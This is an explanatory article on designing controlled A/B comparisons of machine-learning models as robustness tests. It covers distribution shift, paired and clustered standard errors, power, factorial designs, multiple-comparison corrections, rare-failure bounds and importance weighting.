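# Controlled A/B comparison of machine-learning models under varied conditions as a test of robustness

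## What an A/B comparison under varied conditions measures

An A/B comparison runs two or more versions of something under the same conditions and measures how much their results differ. In machine learning, the versions are different models or different configurations of one model. Developers use these comparisons to decide whether a new model should replace the one in service. A comparison on a single set of inputs shows only which model did better on those inputs, so researchers repeat it under other conditions, such as with misspelled text or records from a different hospital. The repeated comparison tests robustness, which is how well a model's performance or behaviour holds up when conditions change.

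A/B comparison is most familiar from websites, but it shares its statistical roots with the randomised trials of medicine, as *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) points out. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, describes a case from Microsoft's search engine Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested longer headlines for advertisements. More than six months later, a developer built the new layout and showed it to a random share of users, while the others kept the old one. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

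In this experiment, the existing layout is the control and the new one is the candidate. The outcome measures are revenue and user experience, and the choice of measure limits what a test can detect. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on evaluating search systems, reports an incident in which search quality degraded and a measure of relevance worsened by 40% in a week. The nearest measure of user behaviour, the ratio of dismissals to job applications, barely changed. An experiment that tracked only that ratio would probably have missed the fault.

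Random assignment lets an experimenter attribute a difference in outcomes to the candidate model. Kohavi, Tang and Xu show how a comparison without it can mislead, using an example from Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software. Subscribers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often because heavy users encounter more errors and also have more reason to stay. Random assignment doesn't depend on how heavily anyone uses a product, so it produces groups that are similar on average in every respect except the variant they receive. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the variant is the cause.

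Let Y(A) be the outcome a user would produce under the control and Y(B) the outcome the same user would produce under the candidate. The effect of interest is the average of Y(B) − Y(A) over all users. Nobody can compute it directly because each user sees only one variant, as *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) explains. The experimenter estimates it by subtracting the control group's average outcome from the candidate group's.

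The estimate is reliable only if assignment is random. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report signs that a caching fault kept the media site Upworthy from assigning headlines at random for about half a year. The fault may have affected 7,004 of the 32,487 headline experiments in their archive, or 22%.

### Live tests and offline tests

The Bing experiment tested the candidate live on real users. An offline test runs the variants on stored or constructed inputs instead. No outcome is missing, because an engineer can give the same question to models A and B, record both answers and subtract one score from the other. This makes random assignment unnecessary. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. A hard question is hard for both models, so its difficulty cancels out of the difference.

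Both designs are called A/B testing. Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination* for an offline study of four older language models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. They took 40 questions from each of three reasoning tasks, had GPT-4 reword them, and gave every model the same original and reworded questions. No users took part, so the results describe the models' answers, not how people respond to them.

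An offline test result can describe performance on the test's own inputs or on the wider population they represent. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates these two quantities, which evaluators often report as one figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its estimate is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of them. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the wider population.

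Live tests use real traffic instead of constructed inputs. A bad candidate model therefore affects real users, so companies often begin with a small share of traffic. The results also cover only the users and weeks in the experiment. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats offline and live testing as complementary. Offline tests catch known kinds of failure before release, and observation in live use finds failures that nobody had thought to test for.

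### Robustness and distribution shift

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts an international standard's definition of robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition doesn't specify the circumstances, so a usable claim must. Freiesleben and Grote make this explicit by defining robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on something else, which they call the modifier. For example, the target might be a model's accuracy, the modifier the spelling of the questions, and the intervention a swap of two letters in every tenth word. A model that passes this test may still fail when someone rephrases the question.

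In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, the ranking of the models changed with the kind of alteration and, for some kinds, with its strength. Alterations with the same name can also differ between studies. Researchers have often written their own code for typos or rewordings, and small differences in that code make scores hard to compare. *perturber* (2026) describes a software service that tries to solve this problem with 68 fixed definitions of alterations.

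A deliberate, specified change of this sort is a perturbation. Distribution shift is the broader term, for any difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it later meets. Let x be an input and y the correct outcome, and let p describe their probabilities in the original data and q in the new data. The joint probability factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

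where p(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given the input. The three standard kinds of shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out in this notation, each change one factor and hold its partner fixed. The everyday examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) differs from p(x), but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs may be given cartoons, which look different but should still be labeled as cats or dogs. Adding typos to test questions deliberately creates a covariate shift, provided the correct answers don't change.

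Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, so that q(y) differs from p(y), while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms do not change. A diagnostic model trained when the disease was rare will then miss cases.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct outcome for a given input changes, so q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a model that learned one region's names will give wrong answers about the same drinks in another.

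No model can withstand every shift. In one example from the same chapter, all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight. The pictures stay the same, so only new labels could reveal the change. Another example is a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that affects older men. The company had samples from patients but took its healthy samples from university students. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease. If two models both scored near 100% on those samples, the comparison would not show whether either could diagnose the disease.

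### Reading four scores

Suppose a company uses model A and is considering model B. It runs both on the same questions, once with the original wording and once with altered wording, and records the share of correct answers.

| | Clean inputs | Altered inputs | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (control) | 80% | 74% | 77% | 6 points |
| Model B (candidate) | 82% | 72% | 77% | 10 points |
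| B minus A | +2 points | −2 points | 0 points | 4 points |

The model effect is the difference between the models averaged over both conditions. B leads by 2 points on clean inputs and trails by 2 on altered ones, so the model effect is zero. The condition effect is the average change from clean to altered inputs, a loss of 8 points. The interaction is how much the difference between the models changes between conditions. Here B's lead goes from +2 to −2, a change of 4 points, which equals B's loss minus A's (10 − 6).

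The same pattern occurs in medical statistics. Penny, Sambrook and Renoult (2026), in *Testing for interactions in multivariate data*, describe two hypothetical drugs, one better for young patients and the other for old ones. The drugs look identical when their effects are averaged over age, so an experimenter who had not recorded age would wrongly conclude that the choice of drug made no difference.

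A claim that one model is more robust than another is a claim about the interaction. B's loss of 10 points does not by itself show that B is fragile, because the alteration may have made the questions harder for any model. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, give the example of self-driving cars, where snow would slow even a perfect driver. They conclude that a system can be called robust or fragile only relative to an alternative. Here the alternative is model A, which lost only 6 points on the same altered questions, so difficulty that affects both models equally cannot explain the other 4 points of B's loss.

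Altering questions does not always make them harder. On a logic task in the study by Yousefi and colleagues, rewording raised Claude 3's score from 40.0 to 82.3, while GPT-3.5's went from 37.5 to 30.2. Only Claude 3's change was statistically significant, and the exact figures are imprecise because the task had only 40 original questions. Researchers testing only Claude 3 might have concluded that the rewording made the task easier.

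A test of robustness also needs the models' scores on unaltered inputs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate under both conditions, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. The second model's narrow lead on the altered data comes from its higher starting accuracy.

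The size of an interaction can depend on the scale. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*, warn that an interaction may appear in differences but not in ratios. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The study tested ten language models as agents, which are systems that use software tools over many steps, and altered the information the agents received. On a benchmark of tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 32.0 to 24.1 and Hunyuan-3-High from 16.0 to 8.3. The losses are almost equal in points, at 7.9 and 7.7, but as shares of the original scores they are 25% and 48%.

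This ambiguity is smaller when the ranking reverses, as it does between A and B. A change of scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones can alter the size of a reversal but cannot remove it. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains this result for psychological data. Xu and colleagues found such a reversal on a second benchmark, which covers office work in banking, consulting and law. DeepSeek-V4-Flash led GPT-5.6-Sol by 88.0 to 85.5 on clean tasks but trailed it by 47.0 to 80.6 on altered ones. The benchmark had only 25 clean tasks, each worth 4 points, so the 2.5-point lead on those tasks could be due to chance. The 33.6-point gap on altered tasks is much harder to explain by chance.

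### Three questions about the same scores

Which model is better on average depends on how often each condition occurs. The average of 77% weights clean and altered inputs equally, but they may not be equally common in real use. If a share w of real inputs resembles the altered ones, B's advantage is 2(1 − w) − 2w, or 2 − 4w points. B leads by 1.6 points when one input in ten is altered. The models tie when half are altered, and A leads when more than half are. A company with mostly clean inputs could reasonably choose B even knowing that it is less robust.

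Which model loses less under changed conditions is a separate question. In the example, it is A, whatever the mix of inputs. But a small loss does not show that a model is good. In the office-work results of Xu and colleagues, Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss of the ten models, falling from 40.0 to 39.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost almost half its score and still finished higher, at 47.0.

Comparing two models does not show whether either is good enough to deploy. If the work requires 90% correct answers on altered inputs, both A and B fail. That requirement has to come from outside the experiment, and NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. An average may also be the wrong measure to set a threshold on. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) observe that a system with 99% accuracy may have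 severe faults within the remaining 1%. For example, an ordinary accuracy score counts a vision system's failure to detect a pedestrian the same as its failure to detect a can in the road.

Answering these questions requires a design that separates real differences from chance, and reasons to expect the result to hold on other data. The evidence comes from tests with altered inputs, naturally different data, retrained models, changes to an agent's task or surroundings, replays of real use with a new model, and randomised tests on live users. Comparisons of offline and live results, along with faults that testing missed, help show how much such experiments can establish about reliability.

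## Designing the comparison so that chance does not decide it

In the four-score example, model B lost 10 points on altered questions and model A lost 6. Other questions of the same kind, or a second run on the same ones, would have produced slightly different losses. The experimenter therefore has to design the test so that chance is unlikely to produce a 4-point gap, and most of the design work comes before anyone runs a model.

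### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter runs every variant under every condition and keeps everything else fixed, including the prompt, the sampling settings that govern how randomly a model picks its words, the tools it may use, and the grader. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same grader and scoring criteria for all models. It allows prompts to differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. In a robustness test, a model with its own prompt should keep it under every condition. Otherwise the effect of a changed prompt could be mistaken for the effect of the condition.

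Some differences in test settings are hard to remove. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) compared five older OpenAI models on 164 programming problems. Four ran without random sampling and with a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The fifth, o3-mini, allowed only one sampling setting and had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so its results may partly reflect those settings. A model's name also does not fully identify the system being tested. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same model may run it at different numerical precision or accept inputs of different length.

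The company also needs to decide on its analysis in advance, a practice known as preregistration. For A and B, it would write down that the interaction is the main result, how many items it will run, and how it will score answers that the grader cannot read. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another, and suggests holding back 20–30% of the items for the reported results as a starting point. A company with 1,000 items would have only 200 to 300 for the final comparison. The sample sizes below refer to those final items.

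Comparing a model with itself helps check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so an analysis that finds differences more often than its stated error rate is faulty.

### Pairing the items

Let a_i and b_i be the scores of models A and B on item i, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paired difference is d_i = b_i − a_i, and its average over n items, d̄, is B's lead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured lead and the lead on an unlimited supply of similar items:

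SE(d̄) = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of d̄. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

Pairing helps when the two models tend to fail on the same items. Their scores, a and b, then have positive covariance, and since Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b), the difference between them varies less than it would if each model had answered its own set of questions.

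The interaction works the same way. Write a′_i and b′_i for the scores on the altered version of item i. Then the interaction for that item is

g_i = (b_i − a_i) − (b′_i − a′_i)

and its average in the example is 0.04, or 4 points. Suppose there are 1,000 items and the standard deviation of g_i is 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√1000 = 0.019, or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 points. The result is evidence that B is less robust than A to this alteration, but B's extra loss could be negligible or almost twice the measured one.

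A standard deviation of 0.6 is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. For model A, this is 0.16 on clean items and 0.19 on altered ones. If the models' disagreements under one condition are unrelated to those under the other, the two variances add to 0.35, giving a standard deviation of 0.59.

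The table shows how the same 4-point interaction looks under three designs. The last row anticipates the problem of related items.

| Items behind the four scores | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A separate set of 1,000 for each score | 2.6 points | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| The same 1,000 for all four scores | 1.9 points | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| The same 1,000, with four questions on each text | 2.6 points | −1.1 to 9.1 |

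The gain is larger when experimenters also average several answers to each question. Wang calculates the effect for models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, two models must differ by 11 percentage points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Either method alone reduces the required difference to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

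### Items that share a source

The formula for the standard error is valid only if the items are independent. Four questions about the same text are not, because a model that misreads the text may get all four wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The standard error that allows for clusters adds up the deviations within each cluster c before squaring them:

SE_clustered(ḡ) = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (g_i − ḡ) )² ]

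Deviations in the same direction then add up. If the 1,000 items consist of 250 texts with four questions each, and the interactions within a text have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The interval now includes zero (last row of the table).

Clustering can greatly increase the standard error on real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one.

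Perturbation tests also create clusters, since five misspelled versions of a question are not five independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles this by resampling whole questions. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, takes all paraphrases of each, recalculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty.

### How many items a test needs

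Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of independent items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation per item and δ the effect to detect. With σ = 0.6 and δ = 0.04, this gives 1,764, so the company needs about 1,760 items. With 1,000 items the power is only 56%. If B's true extra loss were 4 points, a test of that size would miss it almost half the time.

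Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than detecting a simple difference. The company would need only 784 items to detect a 4-point difference between A and B on clean items alone, with Wang's variance of 0.16.

A test with low power that finds no interaction doesn't show that two models are equally robust. To show that they are, the company must decide in advance the largest difference it would regard as unimportant, and the whole interval for the interaction must lie inside that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* follows this approach. If the limit were 2 points, the company would need to test A and B on about 3,460 items for the 95% interval to fit inside it, even if the measured interaction were zero.

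### Four sources of variation

A model's score on an altered question depends on the question, on the particular typo or rewording, and on the answer that the model happens to generate. If the comparison is between training methods, and not between two finished models, it also depends on the random seed that started each training run. Let n be the number of items, m the number of random alterations per item, K the number of answers to each, and S the number of trained copies of each variant. Leaving out the ways in which these sources combine, the variance of the average interaction is roughly

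Var(ḡ) ≈ σ²_item/n + σ²_draw/(nm) + σ²_gen/(nmK) + σ²_seed/S

Adding items reduces the first three terms but not the last, the variation between training seeds. That variation can be large, and a researcher who claims that one training method produces more robust models has to account for it. A company choosing between two finished models can ignore it.

The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose the variance of 0.36 in the running example consists of 0.12 from items, 0.06 from the choice of alteration and 0.18 from repeated answers. If the budget covers three runs of the whole test, the company could ask each altered question three times, which lowers the variance per item to 0.24. It could instead write three alterations of each question and ask each one once, which lowers the variance to 0.20. The second option is better because each alteration gets its own answer, so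 it averages over both alterations and answers.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against setting it to zero to reduce this randomness, unless zero is the setting of interest. At zero, a model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would do so 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In his example, this triples the variation between questions. According to NAAIMES, the answers still aren't fully repeatable at zero, partly because providers process requests in batches.

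The largest source of variation depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) tested 12 models on 10 prompts, with 100 answers per prompt from each model. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers' originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas they contained. Repeated sampling accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively. Tasks with similar average scores can also differ in how those scores vary. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models' scores varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, on the task about tables than on the one about logical fallacies.

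The errors that are easiest to miss come from choices that apply to every item at once, such as which model acts as judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined safety ratings made by language models. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges over particular items accounted for another 17%. The usual standard errors, which ignore such choices, were 53–70% too small in his applications to safety and political ideology. Adding items makes this worse, because the confidence interval shrinks while the error from the judge stays the same. In an A/B comparison, a judge's harshness does little damage if it applies equally to both models, because it cancels out, but a bias toward B's style does not cancel and can be detected only with a second judge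 or human ratings.

Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% in those safety ratings. But Messing cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which meaning-preserving changes to the input explained nearly half of the variance in performance. These shares are specific to each study's wordings, models and items, so a small pilot on the company's own test is a better guide than a published percentage.

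### Combining conditions

The simplest way to test several alterations is to change one at a time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting this way when there are many settings and little time, but points out that it cannot reveal an advantage that depends on two factors together. It also cannot reveal a weakness of that kind. A model may handle typos in short documents and handle long documents without typos, yet only a test on long documents with typos could show whether it handles both together.

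A full factorial design tests every combination of the conditions being varied. Jadhav and colleagues used one to study three kinds of instruction that programmers add to prompts: an output format, a persona such as "expert developer", and a statement of urgency. Each had three levels, including none, which made 27 conditions. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems without any of these instructions and 79.3% when it had to answer in the JSON data format. Adding up the separate effects of JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted a score of 85.4% for the three together, but the actual score was 73.2%, 12.2 points lower. On this model, all eight combinations of three instructions scored below their predictions, by 7.6 points on average. The newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini showed no such shortfall on average.

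The eight shortfalls are weaker evidence than they look because they all depend on the same baseline, the score without instructions. Each predicted score is the sum of the three single-instruction scores minus twice that baseline. If the baseline came out 3 points too low by chance, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2% with the instructions combined, about the same as the 73.8% it scored without them. The instructions cancelled each other's benefits, although tests of each one alone would have led a developer to expect a large improvement.

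Each alteration that can be on or off doubles the number of conditions, so five alterations make 32 conditions, and testing two models under all of them takes 64 runs of the test set. A fractional factorial design reduces this number by using only a balanced selection of the conditions. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) studied five changes to the design and training of a small language model. He coded each change as +1 when on and −1 when off, and trained only the 16 combinations in which the five codes multiply to +1. Each change is on in half of these, and each pair of changes appears equally often in all four on-off patterns. This let him estimate five single effects and ten pair effects from half the combinations. He trained each combination with two random seeds to measure the variation between runs.

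Testing only this selection of combinations causes what statisticians call aliasing. The effect of any two changes acting together cannot be separated from the effect of the other three acting together. More repeats do not help, because the problem comes from which combinations were chosen. The estimates are sound only if effects that need three or more changes are small. That assumption may be reasonable for an engineer looking for the changes that do the most damage on their own, but it is risky for someone worried about a rare combination of three.

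Sengupta's results also show how a one-at-a-time test can mislead. One of the changes, a gate on the model's attention mechanism, reduced prediction error by 0.019 when he added it alone to the basic model. Its average effect over the 16 combinations was an increase of 0.002, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Many comparisons and the worst condition

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. The 4-point interaction has a p-value of 0.035, below the conventional limit of 0.05. But suppose the company tried ten alterations and this was the most striking result. With ten independent tests and no true interactions, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

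The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value must fall below 0.005. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The 4-point interaction would fail at the first step. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all reported findings, which suits an early search for weaknesses. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either Holm's method or the Benjamini–Hochberg method to every pair of models, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

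These corrections concern whether an effect exists. Its size is a separate problem, since the worst of several measured drops is usually worse than the true drop in that condition. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains the mathematics for randomised experiments. Even if each estimate is right on average, the expected value of the largest estimate is at least as high as the largest true value:

E[max(x̂₁, x̂₂)] ≥ max(E[x̂₁], E[x̂₂])

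Suppose B's extra loss is exactly 4 points under each of ten alterations, and the ten measurements have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.9 points. The largest of the ten will average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the company should expect a "worst" extra loss of 6.9 points. In practice all ten measurements use the same clean scores, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller. GPT-4o-mini's 12.2-point shortfall was also the largest of eight, so it may be exaggerated in the same way.

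Small groups make the problem worse. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) showed that common summaries of the gaps between population groups are too high on average, because they include sampling noise as well as real differences. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the effect of selecting both the worst group and the best prompt. They scored 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments by each prompt's accuracy on the worst of eight identity groups. The best prompt improved on the original by 1.9 points. To estimate the gain that chance alone would produce, they resampled the comments many times, shifted every prompt's gain so that its true value was zero, and recorded the largest gain each time. These gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's actual gain.

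Reporting only the worst group's score can also hide progress. In the same study, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, originally the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Naming the initially worst group and reporting its score before and after would have shown the larger gain.

Splitting the items removes most of the exaggeration. The company finds the worst alteration on one half and measures its effect on the other, so luck in the first half does not affect the measurement. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used such splits in *SOTA or Luck?* to check a statistical correction for leaderboards. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The same selection makes scores near the bottom of a leaderboard too low, so bad luck has probably lowered the score of the model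 that looks most fragile in a large comparison.

### Testing whether the answers changed at all

All of these methods need a score for each answer, but open-ended advice may have no answer key, and two answers to the same question will differ in wording even if nothing has changed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test of whether an alteration changes the answers more than the model's own randomness does.

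The tester collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one. A second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester uses the embeddings to calculate two sets of similarities, one among the original answers and one between the original answers and the answers to the altered prompt. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart these two sets are. The tester then pools all 2k answers and, B times, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. If the alteration had no effect, the real grouping is no more likely than a random one to produce a large divergence. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where c is the number of random groupings with a divergence at least as large as that of the real grouping.

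In the first case study, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a health-care question. They expected roles such as comedian or child to change the answers and medical roles not to. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 combined, none of the eight results for medical roles was significant, and five of the eight for other roles were. They concluded that smaller models lacked this pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of their smaller models, changed significantly for three of the four other roles and for no medical role. That matches GPT-3.5's result and fits the expectation better than GPT-4's, which changed significantly for only two of the four other roles. The study covered 72 combinations of model and role, so chance alone would produce three or four p-values below 0.05.

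A second case study used invented patients and questions about cardiovascular treatment. Some changes, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a higher cholesterol level, should, so the study could count both false alarms and correct detections. Phi-3 performed best when the tolerated false-alarm rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B performed best when it was 5%. The third case study kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only the answers from SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly.

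The test detects changes in a model's answers but does not measure whether those changes are harmful. An altered prompt might produce better advice, and a dangerous change in a drug dose might barely alter the embedding. Rauba and colleagues also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts. If an alteration significantly changes A's answers but not B's, B is not necessarily more robust, because the two effects may be almost the same size but fall on either side of the significance threshold. An A/B comparison therefore needs a direct estimate of the difference between the two effects and the uncertainty of that estimate.

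### Failures too rare to see

The standard error of a failure rate breaks down when a test finds no failures. With a rate of zero, the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives zero uncertainty, as if the model could never fail. A better question is how high the true rate p could be without making a clean record surprising. The probability of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

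(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily requests. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

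The rule holds only if the trials are independent, the probability of failure is the same in each, and the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 1,000 trials are ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and all ten attempts at a scenario always have the same outcome, only 100 trials are independent and the bound is 3%. The trials must also be a random sample of the situations that the claim covers. A thousand clean-text prompts without a failure don't bound the failure rate on misspelled prompts.

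If models A and B each complete 1,000 trials without a failure, both have the same upper bound of 0.3% on their failure rate. One could still fail thirty times as often as the other, at 0.3% against 0.01%, and the worse model would have about a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 trials without a failure.

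## When a result under test conditions carries over to other data

A large, well-designed test can establish that model B answers 2% more of a company's test questions correctly than model A. But the company wants to know how the models will compare on the questions its customers ask. Adding more test questions of the same kind would make the estimate of B's lead more precise, but only for that kind of question. To apply the result to other data, the company needs an assumption about how that data relates to the test data.

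### Reweighting a test result

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss when model f answers input x and the correct outcome is y. If the measure is accuracy, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average loss over a distribution. Under the test distribution p and the target distribution q, it is

R_p(f) = Σ p(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)

R_q(f) = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)

A random sample of test items estimates R_p. Importance weighting turns that into an estimate of R_q by counting some items more heavily than others. It relies on a simple identity:

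R_q(f) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so p(y | x) and q(y | x) cancel in the ratio. This leaves the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the estimate is the average of w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) over the test items. Bayram and Ahmed describe this weighting as one of the most common ways to deal with covariate shift in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023).

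Suppose 800 of the company's 1,000 clean test questions are about short documents and 200 are about long ones. In service, 40% of questions will be about short documents and 60% about long ones.

| | Short | Long | Test mix (80:20) | Service mix (40:60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Model B | 88% | 58% | 82% | 70% |
| B minus A | +4 points | −6 points | +2 points | −2 points |

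The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for short documents and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for long ones. With these weights, B's 2-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit. Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because the 200 questions on long documents now determine 60% of it. If scores vary about equally in both groups, the weighted result is only as precise as an unweighted result from (Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/2,000 = 500 questions.

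The calculation assumes that both models would do as well on customers' long documents as on those in the test. This could be false if the test used long contracts and customers send long medical records. A company that takes its weights from last month's chat traffic also assumes that next month's traffic will be similar.

Every kind of input that occurs in service must also have some chance of appearing in the test. If the company had tested only short documents, the weight for long ones would be 0.6 divided by zero, which is undefined. Short documents would contribute 1.6 points to B's lead in service, but long ones could contribute anything from −60 to +60. The company could conclude only that B's lead was between −58.4 and +61.6 points.

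The relation between inputs and outcomes often changes in practice. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 86,000 model configurations to study natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found this kind of change to be the most common. Tables often leave out something that affects the outcome. If a lender records applicants' income but not their debts, a general rise in debt changes the relation between income and repayment.

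### Why new inputs alone are not enough

A company can usually collect a deployed model's inputs long before it learns the correct outcomes. These inputs can show that the data have changed, but may not show how the change affects the model's accuracy.

Suppose a screening model predicts illness whenever a certain mark appears on a scan. Of 1,000 test patients, 200 are ill. The mark appears on the scans of 160 ill patients and 160 healthy ones, so the model is wrong about 200 patients, or 20%. At a new hospital, half of all scans show the mark. If this is a covariate shift, half of the patients with the mark and 40 in every 680 without it are still ill, so the error rate rises to 28%. If it is a label shift, the illness is more common, but the mark appears as often as before among ill patients and among healthy ones. Half of the patients are then ill, and the error rate stays at 20%. Both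 explanations fit the test data and the new scans equally well.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Unlabelled data can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one relation between inputs and outcomes. Collecting more unlabelled scans would not help. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, more unlabelled inputs describe the new population more precisely but cannot show which explanation is true.

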